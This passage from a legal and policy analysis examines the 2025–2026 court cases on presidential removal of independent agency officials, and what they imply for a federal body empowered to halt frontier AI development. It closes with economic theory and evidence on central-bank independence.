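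For a body that could halt frontier AI, the last of these would probably matter most. The White House would review a rule that set a danger threshold, but not an order against one company, because such an order is not a rule. But if the law let the body act against any system that can "greatly accelerate" AI research, as the Sanders-Casar bill does, the Attorney General could declare that "greatly" means at least a hundredfold. The body's head would then have to accept that reading or defy it. Before *Slaughter*, an official with for-cause protection had some chance of keeping the job after such defiance, but most commissioners no longer have that chance.

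### From reinstatement to stay

The dismissed officials won at first because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, only the Supreme Court could overrule it, and no one claimed that Wilcox or Harris had done anything wrong. Trial judges in Washington ordered Harris's reinstatement on 4 March 2025 and Wilcox's on 6 March. A panel of three appeal judges suspended both orders later that month, and the full appeals court restored them on 7 April. Two days later Chief Justice Roberts suspended them again, as HR Dive reported, which put Wilcox out of office for the third time in ten weeks.

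On 22 May, in an unsigned order of about two pages, the Supreme Court let the President keep the officials out of their posts while their cases continued. The majority thought the government was likely to show that both boards exercise "considerable executive power", but declined to say whether the 1935 precedent covered them. It gave more weight to the harm on each side. It thought it would be worse for a removed officer to use the President's power against his wishes for months and then lose her case than for her to miss some time in her job and then win. It added that its order would avoid the disruption of repeated removals and reinstatements.

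Kagan objected to how the majority had described the harm to each side. She wrote that the loss that counted was the public's, not that Wilcox and Harris "would love to keep serving in their nifty jobs". Congress had wanted boards of specialists from both parties that the White House did not fully control, and the public lost those boards for as long as the cases lasted. On the other side, she argued, the harm fell only on the President, not on "the Government", since Congress is part of the government and had passed the laws in question. Fourteen presidents had put up with that harm since 1935. She also pointed out that both women were back in their posts under the lower courts' rulings, so the stay itself caused the disruption it was supposed to prevent.

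The majority's comparison makes sense if one already believes that the President should control these boards. Otherwise, Kagan's account is better, because it identifies the harm that nobody can repair afterwards. A court can award a dismissed official back pay, but if a member of a halting body loses her seat the week before a vote and the company then releases the system, a ruling in her favour a year later does not undo what the system has done since.

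Two months later, in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the product safety commission, which can order recalls of dangerous goods. Trump had dismissed its three Democrats in May. One of them, Trumka, said the dismissals came immediately after they had acted to advance their safety work and protect staff from layoffs. A federal judge in Maryland reinstated them on 13 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Oust Top Consumer-Safety Officials* (2025). They worked for almost six weeks before the Supreme Court stayed the judge's order on 23 July, removing them again.

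The *Boyle* order is shorter than the one in *Wilcox* but probably did more to shape later cases. In it, the Supreme Court told lower courts that its interim orders, though not final, should guide them in similar cases. A judge who thought *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding now also had to consider the *Wilcox* order, which never mentioned it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the stay but wanted the Court to take up the main question at once, because lower courts can't overrule its precedents and delay would prolong the confusion. Kagan objected that the Court's only support for this thinly reasoned order was the *Wilcox* order, which was thinly reasoned too.

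Slaughter won her suit before a trial judge on 17 July 2025 and in the appeals court on 2 September, according to the National Law Review. The appeals judges wrote that the government had "no likelihood of success" against a precedent that directly covered the case. Chief Justice Roberts paused her reinstatement six days later. On 22 September the Supreme Court granted a full stay without giving reasons, and agreed to hear the case before the appeals court had finished with it. Bedoya had meanwhile resigned, so only Slaughter's claim remained. She lost her seat in March 2025, and the final ruling came in June 2026. She was back at work for less than two weeks of those fifteen months.

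By then Wilcox and Harris had already lost in the appeals court in Washington. On 5 December 2025, three days before the Supreme Court heard Slaughter's case, a panel ruled two to one that the President could dismiss them both, reasoning that their boards had too much executive power for the old precedent to cover. The June 2026 ruling weakened their position further. It formally decided only the Federal Trade Commission's case, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the President can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will. None of the commissioners in these three cases permanently regained a seat.

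### Boards that could not act

Some of the dismissals also stopped the boards from working. The labour board has five seats and needs three members to decide a case. It had only three when Trump dismissed Wilcox, so removing her alone left it without a quorum. Apart from her brief returns in March and April 2025, it stayed without one until the Senate confirmed two of Trump's nominees on 18 December, almost eleven months after her dismissal.

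The board's regional staff kept investigating complaints and holding union elections, and its administrative judges kept hearing cases. But anyone who lost before one of those judges could appeal to the board, which had too few members to rule. An employer found to have fired workers illegally could therefore appeal and not have to rehire them while the appeal was pending. An AI company could delay complying with a halt order in the same way if the law suspended the order during an appeal and the body hearing appeals had no quorum.

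The merit systems board hears appeals from federal employees who say that the government has dismissed or punished them unlawfully. It has three seats and needs two members for a quorum. One member had retired in February 2025, so when Roberts's order of 9 April put Harris out for the third time, only one was left, and the board could not review its judges' decisions until October. Meanwhile, the administration was dismissing federal workers in very large numbers, many of whom would ordinarily have appealed to the board. Vacancies alone had left the board without a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, through all of Trump's first term and more than a year of Joe Biden's, because the Senate confirmed no one to fill them. By the end of that period, several thousand cases were waiting.

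The stay left the product safety commission with two members, both Republicans. One departed in August 2025, leaving the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, as the only member. According to Product Law Perspective, the commission regained a quorum on 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed two new commissioners by 51 votes to 47.

The Federal Trade Commission kept operating because it needs only a majority of its sitting members for a quorum. *Supreme Court lets Trump fire FTC Democrat despite 90-year-old precedent* notes that it continued with three Republicans and no Democrats. Companies still faced investigations and lawsuits, but the commission lost its minority members and their dissents.

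### The nuclear commission

Of the bodies in the table, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission most resembles one that could halt frontier AI. It licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and can order one to shut down before an accident happens. In March 1979 it closed five reactors based entirely on a forecast, because engineers had found an error in a calculation of how much stress an earthquake would put on their pipes. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

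Congress designed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to be independent. Before 1975, one agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it because the two jobs conflicted. The new commission had five members, no more than three from one party, with five-year terms and the usual three grounds for removal. Hanson was the first commissioner any president had dismissed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

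Trump himself had appointed him in 2020, and Biden made him chair the following year, NOTUS reports. In 2024 the Senate confirmed him for a second term, which would have run until 2029, according to *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025), a statement from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

On 23 May 2025, three weeks before the dismissal, Trump signed a set of orders intended to speed up reactor construction. One required the commission to rewrite its rules and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. In that order, Trump blamed the commission for guarding Americans against remote risks without enough regard for how that caution harmed the country. Trump regards new reactors as a key source of electricity for AI. In *White House fires NRC commissioner*, Behr (2025) reported speculation that the White House was planning to take a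 much stronger role in deciding whether new designs were safe.

A White House spokeswoman told reporters that "all organizations are more effective when leaders are rowing in the same direction" and that the President reserved the right to remove people who exercised his executive authority, according to Michigan Public. She did not mention any vote, error or delay of Hanson's. The dismissal therefore looks more like a statement about who sets the commission's direction than punishment for a particular safety decision. That may have worried the remaining commissioners more, since they could not protect themselves from dismissal just by avoiding whatever Hanson had done.

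One can defend the dismissal. Voters elected Trump, building reactors was one of his declared aims, and a safety regulator can be too cautious as well as too lax. If the commission blocks plants that would have been safe, people get more expensive and more polluting electricity, and they cannot vote the commissioners out. But Trump could already change the commission's course lawfully by choosing its chair, filling seats as they fell vacant, and asking Congress for new deadlines.

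Both critics and supporters of nuclear power opposed the dismissal. *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, called it an attack on the commission's integrity. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, warned that removing commissioners arbitrarily creates uncertainty that "threatens to delay America's nuclear energy expansion". A reactor runs for decades, under many presidents, so a licence is worth less to its owner if the public or the next administration suspects that the commissioners granted it out of fear for their jobs. AI companies might come to feel the same way about safety certificates for their systems.

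The commission said that it had worked with fewer than five members before and would do so again. One member's term ran out on 30 June 2025. The Senate reconfirmed him four weeks later, but another member then resigned. That left three commissioners, two of them Democrats. The commission needs three for a quorum, so one more dismissal would have stopped it from voting. In September both Democrats, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, told senators that they too could be dismissed. This is good evidence that they had the threat in mind, but it does not show that either of them changed a vote because of it.

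Hanson said that Trump had acted "without cause" and against the law, but he does not appear to have sued. If he had, the stay in *Boyle* five weeks later would almost certainly have kept him out of office. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that, according to critics of the *Slaughter* ruling, presidents could now use it against the nuclear commission. The commission writes binding rules, grants licences and orders plants to close, so its members could hardly argue that they exercise no executive power.

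### The jobs figures

A halt order depends on a finding, and a president who dislikes the finding may replace the person responsible for it. The clearest example from 2025 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers each month to estimate how many jobs the economy has gained or lost. It publishes a first estimate before all the replies are in and revises it over the next two months. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000.

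Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He gave his reason publicly, writing that the numbers were "rigged" to make him and his party look bad, but offered no evidence. The commissioner serves a four-year term, but the law sets no grounds for removal, so the dismissal was almost certainly legal.

The accusation against McEntarfer was unfounded. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, said that hundreds of people produce the figures and that the commissioner sees them only when they are finished. Critics could fairly complain that fewer employers now answer the survey and that large revisions make the first estimates less useful. But the revision that angered Trump was in the right direction. On 5 September, after McEntarfer's deputy had taken over, the bureau revised June down again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs.

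The statisticians evidently kept following the data. That is mildly encouraging, though the protection came from their procedures, in which a large staff applies a published method and nobody at the top has much room to adjust the answer. A threshold based on the number of calculations used in training would offer much the same protection. With a capability threshold, however, a frightened director could change the finding without falsifying anything, for instance by asking for another round of tests.

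### The copyright report

Perlmutter's case is more closely related to AI, but the evidence about motive is much weaker. As Register of Copyrights, she ran the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. On Friday 9 May 2025, the office published an advance version of a report on whether AI companies may train their systems on copyrighted works without permission. The office concluded that some training would count as fair use, the legal doctrine that allows certain unlicensed copying. But it said companies go beyond fair use when they use vast collections of such works commercially to make material that competes with the originals, especially if they got the works illegally.

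Trump dismissed Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, the next day. She believes the report was the reason, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Won't Immediately Let Trump Fire Copyright Office Head*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, a page by lawyers who support her, says more cautiously that the administration was "seemingly" punishing her for it.

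Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal* recounts that Trump had dismissed Perlmutter's superior, the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May, before the report came out. The White House's stated complaints about Hayden concerned diversity programmes and children's books, not AI. The one-day gap between the report and Perlmutter's dismissal suggests a link, but the administration had already begun to take over the Library and might have dismissed her anyway. Hayden's dismissal could also have given the office a reason to rush the report out unfinished, before Perlmutter was dismissed too.

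The timing is therefore consistent with retaliation, a general clear-out, or both. Internal emails or sworn testimony could show which it was, but the courts may never ask for them, because the main legal question is whether Trump had the power to dismiss her. If he did, his reason hardly matters. An official who serves at will can seldom prove that she was dismissed over a finding, because the President never has to give a reason.

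### Perlmutter's case since then

Perlmutter is nevertheless the only dismissed official in the table who has kept her post, and for an unusual reason. By law, the Librarian appoints the Register and supervises her work. Perlmutter argues that only a lawful Librarian can dismiss her, and that Todd Blanche, the Justice Department official Trump named acting Librarian, is not one. The trial judge refused three times to reinstate her because he did not accept that harm to the institution was harm to her.

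On 10 September 2025, an appeals panel disagreed by two votes to one. It held that the judge had ignored a "genuinely extraordinary situation", according to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Says Perlmutter Can Resume Register Role Pending Lawsuit Against Trump* (2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the majority thought Perlmutter's dismissal was probably unlawful under both the Copyright Act and the statute on filling vacancies. On 1 October, the full court declined to rehear the case.

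The government asked the Supreme Court for a stay. The Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) called the ruling improper interference with the President's power to remove executive officers. The argument is respectable, because the Register does more than advise Congress. The administration considers some of the Register's work executive, including issuing regulations and deciding copyright applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denied Rehearing in Copyright Chief Reinstatement Case* (2025). The justices deferred the request until they had decided *Slaughter* and Cook's case. On 30 June 2026 they refused it in two sentences, adding that this was "not a ruling on the merits", as Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reports.

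The dispute is back in the appeals court. On 31 August Perlmutter asked it to keep her in office for the rest of the case, citing the ruling that kept Cook in office, according to Robertson's *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads that ruling as confirming that a court can sometimes keep an official in post during a lawsuit if she is likely to win, which supports Perlmutter on that point. The administration replies that a decision about the Federal Reserve gives her no such right, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

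Two Democratic members of Congress have taken her side. Their lawyers, Wydra, Gorod and colleagues (2026), contend in *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle* that *Slaughter* concerned agency heads whom the President appoints, and that he has no inherent power to remove officers he did not appoint. They filed the brief in September, when the court had not yet set a date for argument.

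If that argument succeeds, it will matter to anyone designing a body to study AI systems and report to Congress, since such a body may still be allowed independence under *Slaughter*. Perlmutter's report was the kind of advice this body would give. Her example also suggests keeping the body's work separate from regulation, because the government's best argument against her relies on the regulatory half of her job.

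But even a complete victory would give her little protection. The law restricts who may dismiss the Register but not the grounds for dismissal, so a Librarian chosen by Trump and confirmed by the Senate could remove her immediately. Congress may also take away the protection she has. In June 2026 the House passed a bill by voice vote that would make the Register a presidential appointee, according to a critical post in Techdirt's *copyright office*. If the Senate agreed, future Registers could no longer argue that the President had not appointed them.

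## Why did the Federal Reserve keep its protection, and could an AI body claim the same?

Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, has also kept her post, on firmer legal ground than Perlmutter. The Federal Reserve is the US central bank, which steers interest rates and lends to banks in a crisis. In a five-to-four ruling on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court kept Cook in office while her lawsuit continues and upheld the law that protects governors from dismissal without cause. If a body that could halt frontier AI fitted the same exception, Congress could make it independent too.

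### The accusation and the dismissal

Cook joined the board in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the agency that oversees the big mortgage-finance companies, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. Justice Thomas's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) gives the details. In June 2021, before she joined the board, Cook borrowed $203,000 to buy a property in Michigan and stated that it would be her main home for at least a year. Two weeks later she borrowed $540,000 for a property in Georgia and made the same statement about it. Lenders often charge lower interest on loans for a main home, and a borrower who lies to get the lower rate commits a crime. Cook denies any fraud. Her lawyers call the Georgia statement an inadvertent mistake, according to The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa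 Cook* (2026), and prosecutors have not charged her.

Trump demanded Cook's resignation within half an hour of Pulte's post. Five days later he sent her a dismissal letter, something no president had done to a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. He wrote that her conduct showed "gross negligence" at the least and that he had lost confidence in her integrity. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that Cook calls the mortgages a pretext and says Trump wants her out because they disagree about monetary policy. Trump has kept pressing the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates.

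Whatever his motive, the episode shows how a president could try to get around for-cause protection. He needs an accusation unrelated to the official's decisions, and he has agencies that can look for one. Pulte's agency had obtained Cook's mortgage documents, and since *Collins v. Yellen* the President has been able to fire its director at will.

On 9 September 2025 Judge Jia Cobb, a trial judge in Washington, ordered the board to let Cook keep working. She thought "cause" covered only an official's conduct in office, and that the Constitution entitled Cook to a hearing before her dismissal. An appeals panel voted two to one against suspending the order. The Supreme Court had let the removals of Wilcox, Harris and Boyle take effect at this stage of their cases, but it left Cook in her post and heard argument in January 2026.

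### What "cause" now means

The government accepted, for this case, that Congress may protect the governors from removal, but argued that the protection was weak. The law provides only that a governor serves for 14 years "unless sooner removed for cause by the President", without defining cause or describing any procedure. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for himself, Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter*, thought each of the government's arguments would make the governors removable at will.

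The government argued that the President alone decides whether he has cause, and that judges therefore may not review his decision. Roberts agreed that only the President can choose to dismiss a governor, but held that courts decide which reasons the law allows. The government had conceded that a court could step in if a president gave no cause at all, and a judge cannot tell whether a president has given cause without first deciding what counts as cause.

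Roberts rejected both sides' definitions of "cause". The government would have accepted any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not a mere policy disagreement. Cook would have accepted only the usual three grounds and ineligibility for the office, which would have excluded anything she did privately before 2022. Roberts set a "substantial threshold" somewhere in between. Whether a president has met it depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A judge should ask whether the stated reason shows that the governor is unfit for the post, or whether the president just wants someone "more congenial".

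Roberts's reason for this threshold would apply equally to people deciding on a halt order. If any misstep in an official's past could justify dismissal, he wrote, the official would think about that before each vote. But he gave judges little guidance on applying the threshold. A false statement on a mortgage application is serious, and it has some connection with supervising banks but less with setting interest rates, and a governor does both.

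The threshold may also be lower outside the Federal Reserve, because Roberts based it on that institution's "unique historical status and role". In 2021 the Court described "for cause" as weaker protection than the three traditional grounds, a point Thomas stressed. Drafters of a law for another body would therefore be unwise to rely on the word "cause" alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could list specific causes in the Federal Reserve's law, or spell out how a hearing must work.

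Cook won on narrower ground, because Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer the accusation. In two cases from 1901 and 1903, the Court had written that "notice and hearing are essential" before an official with a fixed term is dismissed. Roberts inferred that Congress had this rule in mind when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. The President must explain the evidence, provide a way to reply and set a deadline. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet these requirements. The President need not hold a trial or even meet the governor, since an exchange of documents can be enough.

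Thomas has a good textual objection to this. In July 1935 Congress allowed members of the National Labor Relations Board to be dismissed only "upon notice and hearing". A month later it restored the words "for cause" to the Federal Reserve's law, after accidentally dropping them in 1933, but did not mention notice or a hearing. Roberts answers that Congress often spells out rules that would apply anyway, to be safe.

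The last dispute was over what a court can do while a case continues. The government wanted Cook to leave office in the meantime and perhaps collect back pay if she eventually won. Roberts replied that a president could then keep a governor out of office for a very long time without good reason. He found that judges under older law had been willing to protect people already in office until another court settled who was entitled to the position. Thomas said that the Court had never before upheld an order blocking the President's removal of an executive officer.

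### What has happened since

The ruling did not decide whether Trump may remove Cook. No court has established what she did or whether it amounts to cause, and the record before the justices did not contain the mortgage documents. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the President may try again. Justice Barrett objected that the trial judge's order, as worded, bars Trump from removing Cook on the grounds in his letter, no matter how fair the procedure. Roberts read the order as blocking only the August 2025 dismissal.

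Trump is trying again to remove Cook. Mena and English report in *White House renews its attempt to remove Fed Governor Lisa Cook* that the White House sent Cook's lawyer a letter on 5 August 2026, repeating the accusation and allowing 21 days for a written reply. On 7 October Trump set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to remove her. Roberts had used the same phrase for a panel that President Taft convened before dismissing two officials, and had cited that panel as an example of more process than the law requires. The White House planned a closed hearing of up to four hours, with written statements before and after it.

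On paper, this is more than the Court asked for. But all three committee members are people Trump chose for government jobs: Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who leads the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for Labor Secretary. Cook's lawyer says Hassett had already declared that the President has cause to fire her. PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reports that her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased".

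The White House moved the hearing from 5 November to 14 December, and both sides asked Judge Cobb to pause the lawsuit until the hearing is over. On 17 November Cook's lawyer released a letter in which he said she would not take part and called the panel a façade for a decision already made. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the panel has reserved the right to draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. Cook was still a governor in early December 2026.

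Cook's right to a hearing still leaves the first decision to the President, who is not a neutral judge. So far it has given her time, more than fifteen months since the first dismissal. A member of a halting body could vote on several systems in that time. Whether the protection does more than delay removal will depend on how strictly judges apply the "substantial threshold" if Trump dismisses her again.

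### Descent from the early banks

This assumes that Congress may protect the governors from removal. The government did not dispute that, but Thomas did. Roberts answered him in a few paragraphs, which now matter more than the rest of the opinion to anyone hoping to extend the exception.

During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It then chartered the Bank of North America, whose directors answered to private stockholders, so that politicians could not create more money whenever they needed it. In 1791 the first Congress under the Constitution chartered the First Bank of the United States on a similar plan. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed it, argued that even a suspicion of political control would weaken the bank's credit and do the most harm in a crisis. The Second Bank followed in 1816. The President appointed and could remove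 five of its 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the other 20.

President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, and the country went through repeated financial panics before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Like the Second Bank, the new system was partly private, with commercial banks owning its twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Board of Governors, whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms, oversees the regional banks. The governors share control of monetary policy with representatives of those banks on a separate committee. The board sets its own budget.

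Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve carries on the founders' principle that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference". He admitted that the Fed has far more power than the early banks had, but thought a central bank need not keep its eighteenth-century form. In a separate opinion, Kavanaugh said more frankly that he would not risk destabilising the economy by leaving the question open.

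Thomas replies that the early banks had no executive power to protect. They did not officially set monetary policy, hold other banks' reserves or regulate anyone. The Board of Governors writes binding rules, punishes banks and bars individuals from working in banking, all of which is executive work under *Slaughter*. Thomas adds that the Federal Reserve's designers did not think they were reviving an American tradition. Paul Warburg, its main architect, admired Germany's central bank and compared American banking to that of the Medici era.

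Roberts answers that the early banks did act as a watchdog over state-chartered banks, which is partly true. The early banks could restrain a state bank by presenting its notes and demanding coin, as any large creditor could, but they could not fine it or order it to close.

Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She cited Justice Sotomayor's *Slaughter* dissent on this point. Sotomayor would resolve the tension by protecting more agencies, while Thomas would protect none. Barrett left the question open because the parties had not argued it.

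Thomas has the better historical argument. The danger of upsetting financial markets, the government's concession and a century of practice explain the Federal Reserve's exception more easily than any close resemblance to a bank of 1791. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the distinction between the Federal Reserve and every other agency currently depends on two justices.

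### Testing an AI body against the exception

*Slaughter* left room for other functions "traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch", and the Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for founding-era counterparts when it considers them. No court has ruled on an AI body, so what follows is inference from the two opinions.

Supporters of an AI body could apply Roberts's own reasoning, which required the Federal Reserve to follow the principle behind the early banks but not to match them in detail. The founders gave up some control over money because they expected politicians to sacrifice its long-term value to urgent needs, and because even the suspicion of this would do damage. Both concerns also apply to a finding that an AI system is too dangerous to release. A president who wants to win a race has an immediate reason to want a favourable finding, while the harm may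 come under a later president. Few people would trust a safety clearance from an official who feared losing her job.

This argument applies to too many other agencies. Nuclear safety, air safety and the approval of medicines also set long-term risks against short-term political gains. A Court that accepted the argument for AI would have to explain why the nuclear commission does not qualify, and would soon undo most of *Slaughter*. Roberts avoided this problem by tying the exception to monetary policy. A halt order is also a command to a private company, and he treats such commands as plainly executive.

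Early American history offers little precedent for an independent AI body. The Patent Act of 1790 put the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General in charge of approving inventions, and the President could dismiss all three. A closer precedent dates from 1838, when steamboat boiler explosions were killing passengers. Congress required safety inspections and had federal judges, rather than the President, appoint the inspectors. But this was half a century after the founding, and the inspectors were local experts who issued certificates, not heads of a national agency.

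A body modelled more closely on the early banks would get its power from what it owned. For instance, a chartered corporation could buy a large share of the country's AI chips and refuse to rent them for dangerous training. The public fund in Sanders's June 2026 bill is somewhat similar, since its power would come from its shares. But the President would nominate all of the fund's commissioners, whereas private stockholders chose most of the Second Bank's directors. If the private owners of an AI corporation were AI companies, they would choose the people meant to stop them. The corporation also couldn't halt a company that had enough chips of its own, because it could only withhold the chips it owned.

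If Congress designed an AI body in its usual way, with presidential appointees who issue binding orders, the body would therefore very probably fail the test. The Federal Reserve also had a century of practice in its favor, and the government conceded the point. A new AI body would have no such history, and the Trump administration would be very unlikely to make the same concession for it.

### Could the Federal Reserve do the job itself?

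Congress might try to avoid the problem by giving the power to halt AI to the Board of Governors, whose members already have protection. Roberts seems to have foreseen such a move. He wrote in a footnote that the Court was upholding the Federal Reserve with its "existing enforcement authorities", and was not suggesting that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

This warning is not a ruling. The best argument against it is that AI may soon affect employment, prices and the stability of banks, which all concern a central bank. That argument might justify rules on how banks use AI, but it would be a stretch to apply it to an order that stops a training run because the system could help someone make a biological weapon.

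Even the board's existing supervision of banks has a weaker basis for protection than its monetary policy. The board examines banks, writes rules for them and can fine them $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements. The footnote appears to cover these powers for now. But Barrett asked whether all of them have the necessary connection with monetary policy and, if not, whether the Court had simply exempted the old ones. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, also considers it an open question how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while protected.

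Defenders of the board can point out that a central bank has to know which banks are sound because it lends to banks in trouble. This argument is strong for the board's bank examinations but weak for its regulation of debit-card fees.

Adding AI to the board's duties could therefore put the Federal Reserve at risk. An AI company that received a halt order would have a strong reason to argue that officials protected from removal may not issue one. A court that agreed might strike down only the new power, but it could also reconsider how much executive power the governors may have. Four justices have already voted to let Trump remove one of the governors.

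## What can an AI body copy from independent central banks?

An AI body of the usual kind very probably cannot share the Federal Reserve's legal exception, but legislators could still copy how central banks work. Most rich countries leave interest rates to unelected officials. Economists' argument for this concerns promises that a government makes sincerely but later has good reason to break. A promise to halt AI development at a danger threshold may be such a promise.

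### Why sincere promises fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain to illustrate the problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A government does not want people to build houses on the flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But everybody can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so people build there and the government pays for the dams. The government makes the best decision available at each moment but ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind.

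Inflation works in much the same way. Workers and companies agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If the central bank then creates more money than they expected, prices rise faster than wages, so companies hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. A government that has promised low inflation therefore has a reason to allow a little more. But workers know this and ask for higher wages from the start, so inflation rises without reducing unemployment.

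Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, write the policymaker's problem as a loss to keep as small as possible:

L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much surprise inflation helps. The first term grows with the square of inflation, so each extra point hurts more than the last. The second term is the benefit of surprise inflation, which reduces the loss.

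Suppose the policymaker is free to choose inflation after people have formed their expectations. Raising inflation slightly adds to the loss at a rate of aπ and reduces it at a rate of b. The policymaker therefore raises inflation until the two are equal, which gives aπ = b, or π = b/a. This result doesn't depend on expected inflation, so the policymaker will choose b/a whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect b/a and inflation doesn't surprise them.

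With a = 2 and b = 4, inflation is 4/2 = 2 percent. The surprise term is zero and the loss is (2/2) × 2² = 4. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation and people believed it, the loss would be zero and unemployment would be no higher.

A bare promise of zero inflation will not achieve this, because people would not believe it. If they did, the policymaker could choose 2 percent inflation instead, and the loss would be 4 − (4 × 2) = −4, which is lower than the loss from keeping the promise.

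Reputation makes promises a little more credible. In Barro and Gordon's model, a policymaker who breaks a promise faces a period in which people don't believe its promises, a loss of 4. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains 4 immediately, and most people care less about a later loss than an immediate gain, so that promise still isn't credible. A less ambitious one can be. With the numbers above, a policymaker who values the next period at 90 percent of the present one can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.1 percent. One who values it at only half, perhaps because of an approaching election, can't credibly promise less than about 0.67 percent.

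### Appointing someone stricter

A government can also hand the decision to a person who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from this. In the example above, a central banker with an a of 4 instead of 2 would choose 1 percent inflation. The public, whose a is still 2, would then lose 1 instead of 4.

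Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker gives inflation more weight than the public does, but not unlimited weight. The limit is needed because his model includes supply shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, which can push up prices and unemployment together. A central banker who cared only about inflation would respond to such a shock by letting unemployment soar.

The economic case for removal protection is that appointing a strict central banker achieves little if the politician can dismiss her as soon as her strictness becomes inconvenient. The theory still has support among economists. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues put the same problem into a modern model of the economy and calculate that it causes a large loss of welfare.

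But job security does not explain why a central banker would do what the government appointed her to do. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that officials keep to their mandate because the public and their professional peers respect them for it. This works only if officials care about that respect more than about popularity or their next job, and only if outsiders can tell whether they have kept to the mandate.

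### The evidence on inflation

Alesina and Summers published the best-known test of the theory in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They scored the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries, on a scale with a maximum of 4, and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Their growth and unemployment were no worse, which suggested that a country could have low inflation without giving up growth or jobs.

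The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review of such studies, notes that Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams and did not control for anything else that affects inflation. When the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer added controls in 1997, the link between independence and low inflation disappeared. In the same year, Campillo and Miron controlled for political instability, openness to trade and income in 18 rich countries, and found that independence lowered inflation substantially. Their result probably deserves more weight because their data began in 1973, while Fuhrer's went back to 1950. Until the early 1970s, most of these countries had fixed exchange rates, which left their central banks little control over inflation.

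Independence is also hard to measure. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) built a widely used index from 16 features of central bank law, including how a governor can lose the job, who has the last word on policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. On its scale of 0 to 1, Germany scored 0.69, the United States 0.48 and Japan 0.18. Yet in the 1980s Japan had the lowest average inflation of the 18 rich countries in the Congressional Research Service's table, at 2.5 percent, while Greece, with a score of 0.55, averaged 20.1 percent.

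One reason for such mismatches is that a central bank's legal independence can differ from its independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti therefore also counted how often central banks changed governors. In developing countries, frequent changes went with high inflation, while the legal index did not predict inflation. This fits the idea that dismissals do damage, although a government may also dismiss a governor because inflation is already high.

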